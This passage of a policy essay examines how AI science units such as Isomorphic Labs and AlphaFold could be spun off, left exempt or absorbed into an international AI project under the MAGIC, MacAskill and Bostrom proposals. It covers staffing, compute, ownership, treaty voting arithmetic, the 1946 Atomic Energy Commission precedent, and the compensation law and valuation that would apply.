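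#### Moving the staff

A court that transfers a science team's patents can't make the researchers stay in their new jobs. Rives took a core group of colleagues with him, and Friedman told Goldman that he invested because this team had invented protein language modelling. If the group had scattered, as AlphaFold's did, Friedman might have had no team to invest in.

A spin-off could give its researchers shares, and the order could forbid Alphabet from hiring them back for a few years. But the international project would want many of the same people. Under MAGIC, the project could offer machine-learning engineers the only legal access to the largest training runs, while a protein company could offer them interesting biology and perhaps a share in future drugs.

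To work on the co-scientist, the spin-off would need engineers who understand how Gemini behaves and why it makes mistakes. These are also the people a government might least want to send to a private company outside the project. If they stayed behind, the spin-off would need Google's help whenever a Gemini update broke its tools.

#### Supplying computing power

A spin-off from Google would need a transition period like AT&T's, during which Google would have to sell it computing power at a fair price. The new organisation could use the time to sign contracts with other suppliers and adapt its software to their chips. Even a leading university group can find computing power hard to get. The University of Washington's Institute for Protein Design received a computing grant from the foundation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. The institute's head, the Nobel laureate David Baker, called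 the grant "transformational" (Stiffler, 2026, *UW protein institute led by Nobel winner unveils its first AI model*).

A transition period only helps if the new organisation can replace what it will lose. The regional telephone companies could replace AT&T's services by building up Bellcore and buying equipment from other manufacturers. A spun-off science company could similarly replace Google's data centres, but it could not train its own substitute for Gemini, because the treaty would forbid that. It could use an older model with public weights, or buy access to the project's model if one existed. Otherwise the co-scientist would stop working when the transition ended, however long it had lasted.

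One solution would be a permanent right to use the version of Gemini that existed on the date of separation. The model would run in a secure facility that neither Google nor the spin-off controlled. Someone would have to pay for the facility and keep the model secure for as long as scientists wanted to use it.

### Who would own it?

Isomorphic would attract plenty of buyers, but far fewer would want a group that maintains AlphaFold's free database, because it has running costs and little income. The choice of owner would affect who could use the models.

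Private investors would want to charge for the best models, as EvolutionaryScale did, or keep them private and earn money from drugs, as Isomorphic does. They could raise large sums quickly if the business looked promising. But they would want to sell their shares eventually, possibly to a frontier lab. According to TechInformed, Anthropic has bought Coefficient Bio, a New York start-up that applies AI to biology, for about $400 million in stock. Unless a treaty restricted resale, a science unit split off from one frontier lab could belong to another a few years later.

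A drug company would have laboratories, patient data and clinical trial experience that a protein-design team could use. BioNTech, the German company that developed a Covid vaccine with Pfizer, bought the London AI company InstaDeep in 2023, and InstaDeep has since built a language model for genomes. But a drug company would have little reason to share a model that gave it an advantage. Isomorphic works with several competing drug companies, and if one of them bought it, the others would probably stop sending it their data.

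A government could pay for free services that no investor wants. The US government already spends heavily on this kind of science. In July 2026 it announced more than $5 billion in commitments for the Genesis Mission, a national programme to use AI in research that involves more than 15 federal agencies, according to the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026). An American agency could probably run AlphaFold's database easily. But scientists in over 190 countries use it, and some of their governments might not want to depend on Washington for access. The agency's budget could also change after an election. A body with several member governments would reduce both risks, but it would take longer to set up.

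A charity is the owner most likely to give the models away, judging by Biohub. It released ESMC and ESMFold2 under a licence that lets anyone, including companies, use and alter them, and it plans to give researchers free computing credits. It also funds work that a company would find hard to justify. In April 2026, it committed $500 million over five years to producing open data and new measuring tools for models of the cell, including $100 million for researchers elsewhere (Biohub, 2026). The US Department of Energy and the National Institutes of Health have since joined an international effort worth nearly $2 billion, according to Biohub's *Launching the first large-scale scientific initiative combining frontier AI with frontier biology*.

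However, a charity's plans depend on its donors, who can change their minds. Axios reported that when Chan and Zuckerberg made science their main cause, people who had relied on their earlier projects objected. A free school that Chan had opened in East Palo Alto, California, was due to close in 2026.

Biohub's money also comes from the founder of an AI company. Chan and Zuckerberg have pledged to give away 99% of their Meta shares during their lifetimes, mainly through Biohub. If a treaty required science units to be independent of frontier labs, negotiators would have to decide whether a charity funded this way counted as independent. If the treaty's limits on AI lowered Meta's share price, Biohub would have less to spend on the scientists it had taken in.

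## What would absorption into the project mean?

If an international project absorbed a science unit, governments would decide who could use its models, publish its results and sell its drugs. Under MacAskill's design, licensing one drug engine to a company could require two-thirds of the votes in an international body. Under MAGIC, a scientist who told an outsider too much could go to prison. The United States ran a similar monopoly over nuclear technology from 1946, and doctors and biologists benefited greatly from it, though only American ones did in the first year. No proposal describes absorbing a science unit, so the effects on Isomorphic or DeepMind can only be inferred.

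### Why a project would want the scientists

MAGIC would start with scientific discoveries, such as improvements on AlphaFold, so it would want many of the people in companies' science units. Hausenloy and colleagues favor starting there for a political reason. Sharing a discovery with one more country adds almost no expense, so MAGIC could share its findings equally, and a country with no AI industry would get something for joining.

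The argument about cost is right for a protein structure but not for a medicine. Companies usually pay for clinical trials because a patent will keep competitors out for some years. If MAGIC gave every member the same promising molecule, governments would probably have to fund the trials themselves. Hausenloy and colleagues cite the TRIPS Agreement, the World Trade Organization's treaty on intellectual property, as an example of poorer countries gaining access to medicines from richer ones. But TRIPS requires most countries to grant drug patents and lets governments override them only under certain conditions, so it is a poor guide to developing medicines without patents.

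The same paper says that narrow AI outside MAGIC would flourish. A company could legally build protein models below the limit while MAGIC built larger ones, but the two would compete. If MAGIC gave away a much better AlphaFold, Isomorphic would have to offer customers something better still. It might manage this, since it already sells drug design even though AlphaFold's predictions are free.

Outside companies would find it harder to compete for staff. The paper's ban on similar work after leaving MAGIC has no time limit. For someone who had built protein models at MAGIC, "similar" projects would presumably include those at Isomorphic, Biohub and most other places that would want to hire them. These companies would be free to work on narrow AI but might not have enough people to do it.

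A footnote in the paper suggests an alternative to absorption. In some versions, MAGIC would run a "compute bank" that outsiders could use remotely while MAGIC monitored their use. A protein team could then train a large model on MAGIC's computers while still belonging to its company, and members could get many of the same discoveries.

### Who would own a drug engine?

MacAskill's draft treaty for Forethought has clearer rules on ownership. The project owns the intellectual property in its own work, including the models. This would not cover IsoDDE, which Isomorphic built before the project, so governments would have to buy it or take it and compensate the owners. But the project would own any successor trained inside it, and presumably the molecules that successor designed.

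Giving a private company intellectual property and the right to make money from it is a major decision, like releasing a model. The main text of MacAskill's note and the draft treaty both require two-thirds of the votes for such decisions, but only the main text also requires six of the nine founders to agree. Without this condition, the United States could have sole control.

The United States holds 52% of the equity, and the other eight founders hold 15% between them. Another 10% is for countries in good standing, half of it divided equally and half by population. The remaining 23% is for sale in stages to other members, including companies.

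If every share carries a vote, the founders together have:

52% + 15% = 67%

That is just above the two-thirds they need. If one of the eight smaller founders with an average holding of about 1.9% voted no, the rest would need votes from other countries.

But companies' shares carry no votes, and neither text explains whether they still count towards the total. Suppose companies buy the whole 23% and those shares drop out of the count. The American share of the vote is then:

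52 ÷ 77 ≈ 67.5%

The United States could then make every major decision alone. If unsold shares do not count either, it could do so from the first day, before anyone has bought the 23%. It is also unclear whether countries that receive equity for good standing, without joining, get a vote. The table shows how much these details matter.

| Shares that count towards the vote | United States | All nine founders |
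|---|---|---|
| All of them | 52% | 67% |
| All except half of the 23% | 58.8% | 75.7% |
| All except the 23% | 67.5% | 87% |
| Only the founders' shares | 77.6% | 100% |

MacAskill probably did not intend this. The note's summary gives the United States 52% of the votes, as if the figure were fixed, and the two-thirds rule is meant to restrain American power over the most important decisions. Negotiators could fix the problem by restoring the founders' condition or by capping the American vote at 52%.

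The difference could decide which companies get a licence for a drug engine. Suppose an American drug company and the Swiss company Novartis both wanted the successor to IsoDDE. Under the draft treaty, the United States might be able to license it to the American company alone. Under the main text, the United States would need five other founders to agree, and any four founders could stop it. Britain would have good reason to look for three allies, because it would have lost Isomorphic to the project. The United States could block a licence under either text if its share stayed at 52% or more, because everyone else together would have at most 48%.

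Isomorphic has more than 20 drug programmes, so a vote on every licence would be very slow. The members could instead approve a general licensing policy once and let managers sign contracts under it. Or the project could keep the engine and sell only the designs it produces. Approving the model's use is a major decision, but after that the choice of customers and prices might count as ordinary business. A simple majority decides ordinary business, so the United States could settle it alone under either text.

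Licences would also have to outlast the treaty, which permanent rules would replace within five years of the development of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. A drug patent normally lasts 20 years from filing, so a company that licensed a new molecule in 2030 would want a guarantee that its rights would continue under the permanent rules.

### Science in a secure facility

MAGIC's security rules are meant to prevent theft and accidental leaks. Staff would vet research thoroughly before sharing it, even with researchers in member countries. Hausenloy and colleagues explain that a technique for getting the same ability from a smaller model could also make the largest models more powerful. This is a good reason to keep training methods secret, but it hardly applies to protein structures.

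An isolated network would be awkward for most scientific tools. Staff could check AlphaFold's database and then copy it to outside computers, but a system that answers researchers' questions directly could not run on the isolated hardware. The AI co-scientist would need local copies of the papers and databases it searches.

Drug design would suffer more, because it alternates between computer and laboratory work. The model proposes molecules, chemists make and test them, and the results guide the next designs. In each round, designs would leave the facility and results would come back in. If a security check in each direction took a week, ten rounds would take 20 weeks longer. MAGIC could build its own laboratories, but it would still need hospitals for trials.

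The project could keep the weights of a drug-design model secret and still release the drugs it designs. To approve a drug, regulators need to know what the molecule is, how the company makes it, and what it did in tests on animals and people. They do not normally need the weights of the model that designed it. A patent application also has to disclose the molecule, but not the weights.

That would not satisfy scientists who want to check or build on the model itself. When DeepMind and Isomorphic published AlphaFold 3 in *Nature* in May 2024 without its code, many researchers objected, and DeepMind released the code for academic use that November. Under MAGIC's rules, DeepMind might never have been allowed to release it.

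The threat of prison could also make scientists too cautious. Suppose a scientist on the project learned that the model predicted a dangerous side effect in a drug already in trials. The doctors running the trial would need to know at once, and the scientist should not have to wonder whether telling them was a crime. Any project that designed medicines would need a clear exception for safety information.

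MAGIC's looser variant, a small network of laboratories, would suit an absorbed science unit better. One laboratory could do biology and publish by default, while those working on general-purpose models followed stricter rules. According to the paper, however, a network would make security and control harder.

### Staff and drug programmes

Governments could acquire Isomorphic's patents, but its employees could decline to join the project. MAGIC's exclusive computing power might attract someone who wants to train the largest models, but probably not a medicinal chemist in London who already has interesting work and perhaps shares in the company. The chemist would probably also have to sell any shares, because MAGIC would screen recruits for conflicts of interest.

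The ban on similar work after leaving the project would deter some people from joining. A researcher who joined and disliked it might have to leave the field, while one who declined could still go to a university or a drug company. MAGIC could solve this by applying the ban only to people who had worked on general-purpose models.

MacAskill expects that some of the best American researchers would be reluctant to work for a government project. He thinks it would be easier to recruit them to an international one and to get them to accept burdensome security. His design is also the mildest form of absorption in any of the proposals, because the project would contract its work out to companies, letting scientists stay with their present employers. If Google DeepMind won a contract that included its protein teams, their offices and managers might not change, although the project would own their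 discoveries.

Even under MAGIC, researchers may not need to move to a new site. Hausenloy and colleagues note that researchers can do this kind of work remotely, but do not explain how they would do so with hardware cut off from the internet.

Drug programmes could stall during the transfer even if most of the staff stayed. A patent's term keeps running during a dispute over who owns it, so a programme delayed by a year can lose a year of patent-protected sales. Partners might stop sending data until they knew who would see it.

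Sponsoring clinical trials would also be a problem for the project, because international organisations usually have immunity from national courts and a patient injured in a trial must be able to claim compensation. The project would have to waive its immunity for such claims or leave the trials to a company. It could avoid the problem by absorbing only the engine and leaving the drug programmes with Alphabet, but Isomorphic would then depend on the project for every new design.

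### The US Atomic Energy Commission

In 1946 the United States had reactors that were built to make bombs but could also make materials for medicine. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* gave a new civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission, ownership of all fissionable material, the plutonium and enriched uranium that can sustain a chain reaction. The Commission also owned every plant that could make enough of it for a bomb within a reasonable time. Others could own smaller research facilities. This limit was much like a training threshold, except that it depended directly on what a facility could produce.

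Congress abolished patents on inventions useful only for weapons or for making fissionable material, and compensated their owners. It also stopped patent holders from blocking nuclear research, including medical research. Other nuclear inventions remained patentable, but the Commission could let licensed users use essential ones for a reasonable royalty. Newman and Miller write in *Patents and Atomic Energy* that no other part of the Act caused such a bitter fight. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission describes the result as a virtual government monopoly.

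#### Isotopes for hospitals and laboratories

The monopoly did supply radioisotopes for medicine and research. These are radioactive forms of chemical elements, which doctors use to treat cancer and biologists use to follow substances through the body. The Act required the Commission to give preference to research and medical treatment when it distributed them. On 2 August 1946, the day after President Truman signed the Act, a wartime reactor at Oak Ridge in Tennessee began supplying civilian institutions, as Creager (2009) describes in *Radioisotopes as political instruments, 1946–1953*. By 1955 there had been nearly 64,000 shipments, according to Creager's *Life Atomic* (2013). Princeton University's *Beyond the bomb* (2014) lists benefits including cancer treatment with cobalt-60, diagnostic tests still in wide use, and an understanding of photosynthesis.

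This was partly because the Act limited secrecy to data on weapons, fissionable material and nuclear power. The Commission's research contracts could not prevent publication unless a law prohibited it. A biologist who used radioactive phosphorus could publish the results like anyone else. MAGIC would put everyone in the facility under the same secrecy rules, whatever they worked on.

Even so, biologists also came under suspicion. The Commission offered fellowships in medicine and biology as well as physics. After one went to a scientist who had belonged to the Communist Party, Congress in 1949 required an FBI check for every applicant. An absorbed protein team might likewise start under light rules and face stricter ones after a scandal elsewhere in the project.

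#### Foreign scientists

Researchers abroad did much worse at first. In the 1930s the physicist Ernest Lawrence sent isotopes from his California laboratory to colleagues in Europe. He could not resume the shipments after the war, because the Army and then the Commission funded the laboratory. The Act banned the export of fissionable material but not of isotopes, yet officials still held back isotope shipments. By mid-1947 Oak Ridge had 96 unfilled foreign requests, 73 of them for medical research or treatment.

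As Creager recounts, the commissioners voted four to one in August 1947 to allow exports. Foreign laboratories had to report every six months, use the isotopes only as agreed and admit visiting scientists from any country, which also helped American intelligence. About 90% of the foreign uses were in medicine or physiology. The programme still caused a political row in 1949, when a senator attacked a tiny shipment of radioactive iron to a defence laboratory in Norway, an American ally, for research on steel. Britain and Canada were soon selling isotopes too, with fewer conditions.

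An AI project with many member countries would probably not repeat the embargo among its own members. But scientists in more than 190 countries use AlphaFold's database, and some of those countries would surely be outside the project. If the project absorbed AlphaFold, it could cut off their scientists over an unrelated dispute. The governments could prevent this by guaranteeing access to the existing database in the treaty. Access to new predictions would be harder to guarantee. Britain and Canada were able to build their own reactors, but under a training ban no other country could build a larger rival model.

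#### The return of private industry

Eight years later, the US *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* let private companies back into nuclear technology. The Commission could license commercial reactors for up to 40 years at a time, and had to regulate medical uses as lightly as safety and security allowed. The government still owned the nuclear fuel, and no company under foreign control could get a reactor licence. A similar rule on foreign control of AI companies could exclude Isomorphic or its foreign investors, depending on which country wrote it.

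The 1954 Act also gave the Commission ownership of contractors' inventions that were useful in nuclear work, but allowed it to waive its claim. MacAskill's project could likewise waive its claim to medicines. Its members could decide once that companies would own any drug they developed with the project's models, while the project would keep the models.

The US Atomic Energy Commission had to both promote nuclear power and regulate its safety, according to the NRC's *Our History*. Congress separated the two jobs in 1974. An international project that owned a drug engine would have a similar conflict of interest if it also approved other companies' training runs, because it could refuse permission to a competitor.

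This history is encouraging about supply, but less so about absorbing a working business. The government had paid for the reactors, and isotopes were a useful sideline, so it did not have to keep a private company's clinical trials going. The isotopes were also no use for building a bomb, so they resemble a predicted structure or a finished molecule more than a set of model weights. Eight years without private industry may have mattered little to nuclear power, which was barely ready for commercial use, but a wait that long would use up much of a new drug's patent term.

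### The case for leaving development with companies

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) proposes leaving AGI development to one or more companies under government safety rules, while people, funds and governments around the world buy shares. The host government would promise not to seize the companies. Isomorphic already looks a little like this model, because it has state-backed investors from three countries.

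Bostrom mainly argues that property rights and company law already exist and have held up over long use, whereas a treaty organisation would be new and slow to set up. Wide ownership would give influential people in many countries a reason to oppose a seizure. Existing companies, their staff and their investors would be more likely to accept the plan, and private money could replace government funding. Bostrom also doubts that a project with an international staff could keep its secrets. He is not very confident in this view and describes the model as close to the status quo.

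Investors will only fund a drug programme that may take ten years if they expect to own the results. If a government absorbed Isomorphic, even at a fair price, investors could become nervous about every other AI drug company.

Bostrom's model differs less from MacAskill's plan than he suggests. Bostrom sees private investment as a key difference from an Intelsat-style project, but Forethought's version also lets companies and individuals buy shares. Bostrom's model could also lead to absorption. In one version, the government favours a single company, restricts its rivals' access to chips and waives competition law so that the company can buy them. A rival's science unit could then end up inside that company, although the rival's owners would at least have negotiated a sale.

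Supporters of a monopoly think competition makes AI less safe, because a company that stops to fix a safety problem may lose the race if its rivals are close. MacAskill thinks that being able to pause for even a few months at a time could be hugely valuable, and Hausenloy and colleagues expect a competitive market to favour unsafe systems. Bostrom accepts that a single developer may be better if AI is this dangerous, but thinks a company could be that developer. He concedes that China might close its own projects for a joint one but not for an American company.

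*Open global investment comparisons and critique*, a summary of the debate on the forum LessWrong, reports Wei Dai's objection that the model would reward lab leaders and early investors for making a catastrophe more likely. Bostrom replies that governments do not currently tax people for this, and that it might be a mistake to punish them afterwards for following existing incentives. He prefers praise and blame, though he would accept somewhat higher taxes. Critics also object that the model does not lead towards a pause, and Bostrom agrees that a pause would need a different proposal.

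The argument for a monopoly is much stronger for Gemini than for IsoDDE. A race to design better cancer drugs has its own risks, but it does not push anyone to build an AI system that people can't control. A project could therefore take over the training of general-purpose models without having a safety reason to take over Isomorphic too. The AI co-scientist is different because its developers work directly with Gemini, and the project might need some of them to run that model.

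## What does the law require if a unit is taken or sold?

If Britain took over Isomorphic Labs for an international project, it would have to pay the owners, though perhaps not the full market price. If it ordered Alphabet to sell the company instead, Alphabet would probably receive only what the buyer paid. An exemption would usually cost the government nothing. No court seems to have ruled on the seizure of an AI company, so these answers are based on treaties and on cases about shipyards, pesticides and broadband.

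Owners from Abu Dhabi and Singapore can seek protection under investment treaties with Britain, but Alphabet probably can't, because Britain and the United States have no such treaty.

### The Fifth Amendment

American law would apply to Isomorphic's office in Massachusetts, to any American patents and to orders addressed to Alphabet. It would matter more for a science unit inside an American company, such as Microsoft's AI for Science group.

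The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires the government to pay "just compensation" when it takes private property for public use. Courts usually interpret this as market value, the price a willing buyer would pay a willing seller. In *Russian Volunteer Fleet v. United States* (1931), the Supreme Court gave a foreign company the same protection. A president would also need legal authority to seize a unit. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952), the Court stopped President Truman from taking over steel mills during the Korean War, because Congress had not authorised it.

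A limit on training lets the owner keep its property, and American courts seldom order payment for such rules. The leading case is *Penn Central v. New York City* (1978), in which the city refused to let the owner of Grand Central Terminal build a tower above it. The Supreme Court considered the refusal's economic effect, the expectations behind the owner's investment, and the character of the government's action. It found no taking, partly because the station could still earn money. A company that could still run its drug engine and sell the designs would probably lose a claim for compensation for the same reason.

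An order to hand over model weights would be more like a taking. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment. Monsanto had given a federal agency test data to get pesticides approved. The Court held that the company could have a claim over data it submitted while the law promised confidentiality, but not over data it submitted after Congress changed the law to allow disclosure. A treaty might therefore avoid the need for compensation by making disclosure a condition of permission to train, as the MIRI draft does.

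*Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015) makes that less certain. The Court held that the government had to pay raisin growers for the part of their crop it required them to hand over. It reasoned that permission to sell raisins, unlike a licence to sell dangerous chemicals such as pesticides, was not a special benefit that the government could trade for property. A court would have to decide whether permission to sell a large protein model is such a benefit.

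### *Lithgow v United Kingdom*

In Britain, Parliament can take property by statute, and the First Protocol to the European Convention on Human Rights is the main limit on how little it can pay. The protocol allows a state to take possessions in the public interest but does not mention compensation. In *Lithgow v United Kingdom* (1986), the European Court of Human Rights held that a state must normally pay an amount "reasonably related" to the property's value, though not always the full value (judgment on lagen.nu).

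The case was about aircraft and shipbuilding companies that Britain nationalised in 1977. The government valued their shares at what they would have fetched on the stock exchange between September 1973 and February 1974, more than three years before the takeover. Retail prices rose by more than 80% between January 1974 and June 1977, and several of the companies had also grown. The table uses figures from the judgment, including those in Refworld's *Lithgow and Others v. The United Kingdom*, and the owners' valuations are for the day of the takeover.

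| Company | Owners' valuation | Government's first offer | Final payment | Share of owners' valuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vickers Shipbuilding | £25 million | £10.55 million | £14.45 million | 58% |
| Hall Russell | £3.5 million | £0.8 million | £1.5 million | 43% |
| Yarrow Shipbuilders | £16 million | £4 million | £6 million | 38% |
| Brooke Marine | £5 million | £0.81 million | £1.8 million | 36% |

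All four settled in late 1980, more than three years after losing their companies. Hall Russell's former owners said the company had £3.4 million in cash on the day of the takeover, more than twice what they received, though its net assets were £1.6 million.

The owners lost in Strasbourg. The Court held by thirteen votes to five that Britain did not have to allow for the companies' growth after February 1974 when it set the payment, and voted seventeen to one to reject their other complaints about payment. It accepted that a government nationalising a whole industry needs one formula, fixed in advance, and that news of a takeover can distort share prices. It would overrule Parliament's judgment only if that judgment was "manifestly without reasonable foundation".

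*Lithgow* would help Britain less against Isomorphic's investors, who are mostly foreign. The Court held that the protocol's reference to the general principles of international law protects only foreigners, partly because they usually have no vote in the country that takes their property. But Isomorphic has a single registered shareholder, which suggests that the investors might own it through a British holding company. If they do, the government could argue that it was taking a British company's property.

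### LetterOne's forced sale

A forced spin-off would be cheaper for the government, judging by a recent broadband case. The investment group LetterOne bought Upp, a British fibre company, in January 2021. In December 2022 the government ordered LetterOne to sell Upp under the National Security and Investment Act, over the alleged links of LetterOne's ultimate owners to Russia. LetterOne had invested £143.7 million in Upp and reportedly sold it for tens of millions, according to CMS's *UK Court of Appeal rules no right to full compensation*.

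In November 2025, the Court of Appeal rejected LetterOne's claim for the difference between the sale price and the market value. The court held that the proceeds were proportionate compensation because LetterOne had sold on the open market to a buyer of its choice. Paul, Weiss' *UK Court Rules No Right to Fair Value Compensation* notes that working out a fair market value could also be slow and hinder the government. The Act lets ministers give financial help after an order but does not oblige them to.

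If this ruling stands, Alphabet would bear the loss from a hurried sale of Isomorphic. Alphabet could argue that its case was different because it had done nothing wrong and would be selling only because of a new treaty, but LetterOne had also argued that the order had nothing to do with any wrongdoing on its part, according to Casemine's *L1T FM Holdings Ltd & Anor, R (On the Application Of)*.

The law could still change. The UK Supreme Court heard LetterOne's appeal on 10 November 2026 (*R (on the application of L1T FM Holdings UK Limited and another)*, 2026). It has to decide whether the state can leave an owner with less than market value when paying the full amount would not undermine the purpose of the sale. Full payment for a science unit could often meet that condition, since the sale would be meant to separate the unit from a frontier lab, not to punish its shareholders.

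American courts may be no more generous. A 2024 law required ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, to sell the app's US business or face a ban. The federal appeals court in Washington rejected TikTok's claim that this was a taking, partly because ByteDance could still sell.

### The investors from Abu Dhabi and Singapore

Under an investment treaty, a foreign investor can usually take a government to international arbitration instead of relying on that country's courts. MGX, the Abu Dhabi investor, appears to be well protected. Britain's treaty with the United Arab Emirates covers shares, intellectual property and know-how, and protects investors including public companies and development funds, according to the text in the World Trade Institute's *United Arab Emirates* (1992). The treaty took effect in December 1993. The UK government's *UK-Gulf Cooperation Council (GCC) trade deal* (2026)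 confirms that it will remain in place alongside a new trade agreement with the Gulf states.

If Britain expropriates an investment, the treaty requires it to promptly pay the investment's "genuine value" as of just before the taking, or just before the plan became public if that was earlier. The treaty also covers indirect dispossession, and it protects Emirati shareholders when Britain takes the assets of a British company. Any taking must have a public purpose "related to the internal needs" of the country. MGX could argue that giving Isomorphic to a body run by several governments does not meet this requirement. Britain would reply that protecting its own population from dangerous AI is an internal need.

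Britain can end the treaty with twelve months' notice, but these duties would still cover existing investments for another twenty years. If Britain gave notice in December 2026, MGX's present shares would be protected until December 2047. The Emirates could agree to waive the claim, perhaps in return for access to the project's models.

Singapore's Temasek has a weaker claim under that country's older treaty with Britain, which UNCTAD's *Singapore* (1975) lists as in force. The treaty requires compensation at market value, but covers only investments that the host government has "specifically approved in writing", according to the World Trade Institute's *Singapore* (1975). It is not publicly known whether Britain gave Temasek this approval.

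The Trans-Pacific trade agreement, which includes Singapore and which Britain joined in December 2024, is probably more useful to Temasek. Its investment chapter covers assets that an investor owns indirectly, so a holding company should not be an obstacle, and it names governments as possible investors. It requires compensation at fair market value, according to Global Affairs Canada's *Consolidated TPP Text*. But the wider agreement lets a country take measures it considers necessary for its essential security, and Britain would surely rely on that exception. The Emirati treaty has no such exception, so MGX might win a case that Temasek would lose.

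Both funds would have to show that they were acting as commercial investors, because the arbitration centre named in these treaties hears claims by companies and individuals, not by states. Buying shares in a drug-design company alongside American venture funds looks commercial.

#### When a rule amounts to expropriation

The hardest treaty claims would be about exemption, because Isomorphic would keep everything but might not be able to train a larger model. The Trans-Pacific agreement's test for such cases is very similar to the one in *Penn Central*. Arbitrators consider the economic effect, the investor's reasonable expectations and the character of the measure. Non-discriminatory rules that protect public welfare do not count as indirect expropriation "except in rare circumstances", according to Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Indirect Expropriation Under the TPP* (2015).

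A limit on training that applied to every company would probably not count as indirect dispossession. The government's case would be weaker if the project refused Isomorphic permission to train a model and then trained a similar one itself. The Emirati treaty has no similar guidance, so arbitrators would have more freedom to decide what counts as indirect dispossession.

Any claim would be against Britain, since the international project is not a party to these treaties. Britain could have to pay for a drug engine that all the members used. A sensible founding agreement would set out how the members would share the cost before any government took anything.

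### What is Isomorphic worth?

A young drug company is hard to value because most of its possible income is years away and may never arrive. Suppose that a partner has promised Isomorphic $1 billion if a drug reaches the market in eight years, and that the chance of this is 8%. A buyer who wants a return of 10% a year would value the promise at:

$1 billion × 0.08 ÷ 1.10^8 ≈ $37 million

All the numbers in this example are invented. The next table changes them one at a time, then all together.

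| Case | Chance | Years until payment | Discount rate | Value today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 8% | 8 | 10% | $37 million |
| Lower chance | 4% | 8 | 10% | $19 million |
| Higher chance | 12% | 8 | 10% | $56 million |
| Later payment | 8% | 10 | 10% | $31 million |
| Higher discount rate | 8% | 8 | 15% | $26 million |
| Everything worse | 4% | 10 | 15% | $10 million |
| Better chance, earlier payment | 12% | 6 | 10% | $68 million |

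An expert for the owners and an expert for the government could reach valuations that differ by a factor of almost seven, even if both did the arithmetic correctly. They would disagree most about the chance of success. The owners would argue that IsoDDE designs better molecules than chemists have before. The government would answer that no Isomorphic drug has yet been tested in a patient, so the ordinary failure rate should apply. Both would also have to value molecules that IsoDDE has not designed yet.

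Isomorphic's last funding round offers a simpler guide, but even a reported valuation of about $50 billion would not establish what the company is worth. It may overstate the value, because venture investors often have the right to get their money back first in a sale, which can make their shares worth more than ordinary ones. But buyers usually pay extra for control. In *Lithgow*, the owners put this premium at an average of 34% in early 1977. That rate would add $17 billion to a $50 billion company, but the Court accepted a formula that left the premium out.

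The choice of date could matter just as much. A reference period that ended before November 2026 would leave out the latest funding round. A later one might include the effect of the treaty. The treaty could lower the price because Isomorphic could no longer train larger models, or raise it because new competitors couldn't either. The Trans-Pacific agreement excludes changes in value caused by people knowing the expropriation was coming, but it is much less clear whether this exclusion covers the effects of a separate training limit.

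Parliament can also influence the price by setting the valuer's assumptions. When Britain nationalised the failing bank Northern Rock in 2008, the law required the valuer to assume that the bank had no government support. The valuer decided the shares were worth nothing, and the shareholders lost in court. A law on Isomorphic might require the valuer to ignore its access to Google's computers. That would be harder to defend, because Isomorphic's support came from a shareholder rather than from taxpayers.

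Arbitrators sometimes base an award on the amount invested rather than on forecast profits, as a tribunal did in *Metalclad v. Mexico* (2000) for a waste site that had never opened. The government would certainly cite that case, because Isomorphic has raised $7.7 billion, less than a sixth of its reported valuation. But a tribunal would probably give more weight to the recent share sale, since professional investors risked their own money at that price.

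### What a government can transfer

The simplest way to move Isomorphic would be to take its shares. The company would keep its patents, contracts, employees and debts under its new owner. If the government wanted the drug engine but not the drug programmes, it would have to transfer assets one by one.

**Patents** are national rights. A British law can transfer a British patent, but an American court might not recognise its transfer of an American one. Taking the company's shares instead would largely avoid this, because the company would still own both patents.

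**Trade secrets** are harder to move. The company could copy IsoDDE's weights and code in minutes, but some of the knowledge needed to use them well is in employees' heads. The weights and code also get much of their value from being secret. If the project shared the engine among its members, returning the files would not restore that value.

**Partners' data** belongs to the partners or is subject to their contracts, so any limits on Isomorphic's use of Merck's data would bind a new owner too. Privacy law also applies to patient data, and a new use might need a new legal basis.

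**Contracts** between drug companies often have change-of-control clauses, which let one side end the contract if the other gets a new owner. Isomorphic's contracts are not public, so it is unclear whether Merck, Lilly or Novartis has this right. Parliament could override such clauses, as it did for failing banks in the Banking Act 2009. But a dispute over a contract under New York law could still be heard by an American judge, and no law can make an unwilling partner supply useful data.

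**Staff** have different rights in each country. If a British business is transferred to a new employer, its employees normally move with it on their existing terms under the Transfer of Undertakings Regulations of 2006. Employees can refuse to move, but they usually lose their jobs without compensation. These rules don't apply to a sale of shares, because the employer stays the same. Swiss law has similar rules on business transfers, while employees in Massachusetts would generally need new contracts. An international organisation might be immune from employment claims in national courts, so staff would need an independent tribunal to make up for the rights they lost.

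**Published models** mostly cannot be recalled. DeepMind released AlphaFold 2's weights under an irrevocable licence that lets anyone use and share them. Biohub's ESMC and ESMFold2 are also free to use. A new owner could stop publishing updates, and governments could ban the use of old versions, but buying the developer would not give the project exclusive control of those versions.

### Licences, competition law and security reviews

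A government that only wanted a medicine might not need to take the company. It could issue a compulsory licence, which lets someone use a patented invention without the owner's consent in return for payment. The TRIPS Agreement on intellectual property permits this. The government usually has to try to negotiate first, though not in an emergency. The licence cannot be exclusive, so Isomorphic could keep using its own invention. The Trans-Pacific agreement does not treat a licence that follows TRIPS as expropriation, so Temasek could not bring an expropriation claim over one. The Emirati treaty has no such clause.

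A patent licence would work for a molecule but not for IsoDDE, because it gives permission to use an invention without requiring the owner to hand over weights, training data or unpublished methods. Scientists outside Isomorphic would have the legal right to copy its patented ideas but would still have to build the engine themselves.

Competition law can force a sale, but only to fix a competition problem. In 2009 the British authorities ordered the airport company BAA to sell Gatwick, Stansted and one of its Scottish airports. They later made Meta sell the image library Giphy, which went for $53 million, a small fraction of what Meta had paid. An authority could use these powers if Alphabet kept rivals out of drug design, for instance by giving only Isomorphic access to essential data. Fear that Google's AI might become uncontrollable would not be enough, so governments that wanted to separate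 science units for safety would need a new law.

The National Security and Investment Act has a different limit, because it applies only when someone gains control of a company or asset. It is therefore better suited to reviewing Isomorphic's next owner than to giving an order to Alphabet, which founded the company. The government can review a deal for up to five years after completion, as CMS explains, so a buyer would want clearance in advance. The Act also covers intellectual property, so ministers could examine a transfer of AlphaFold's code from Google to a new organisation.

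### Biohub's charitable status

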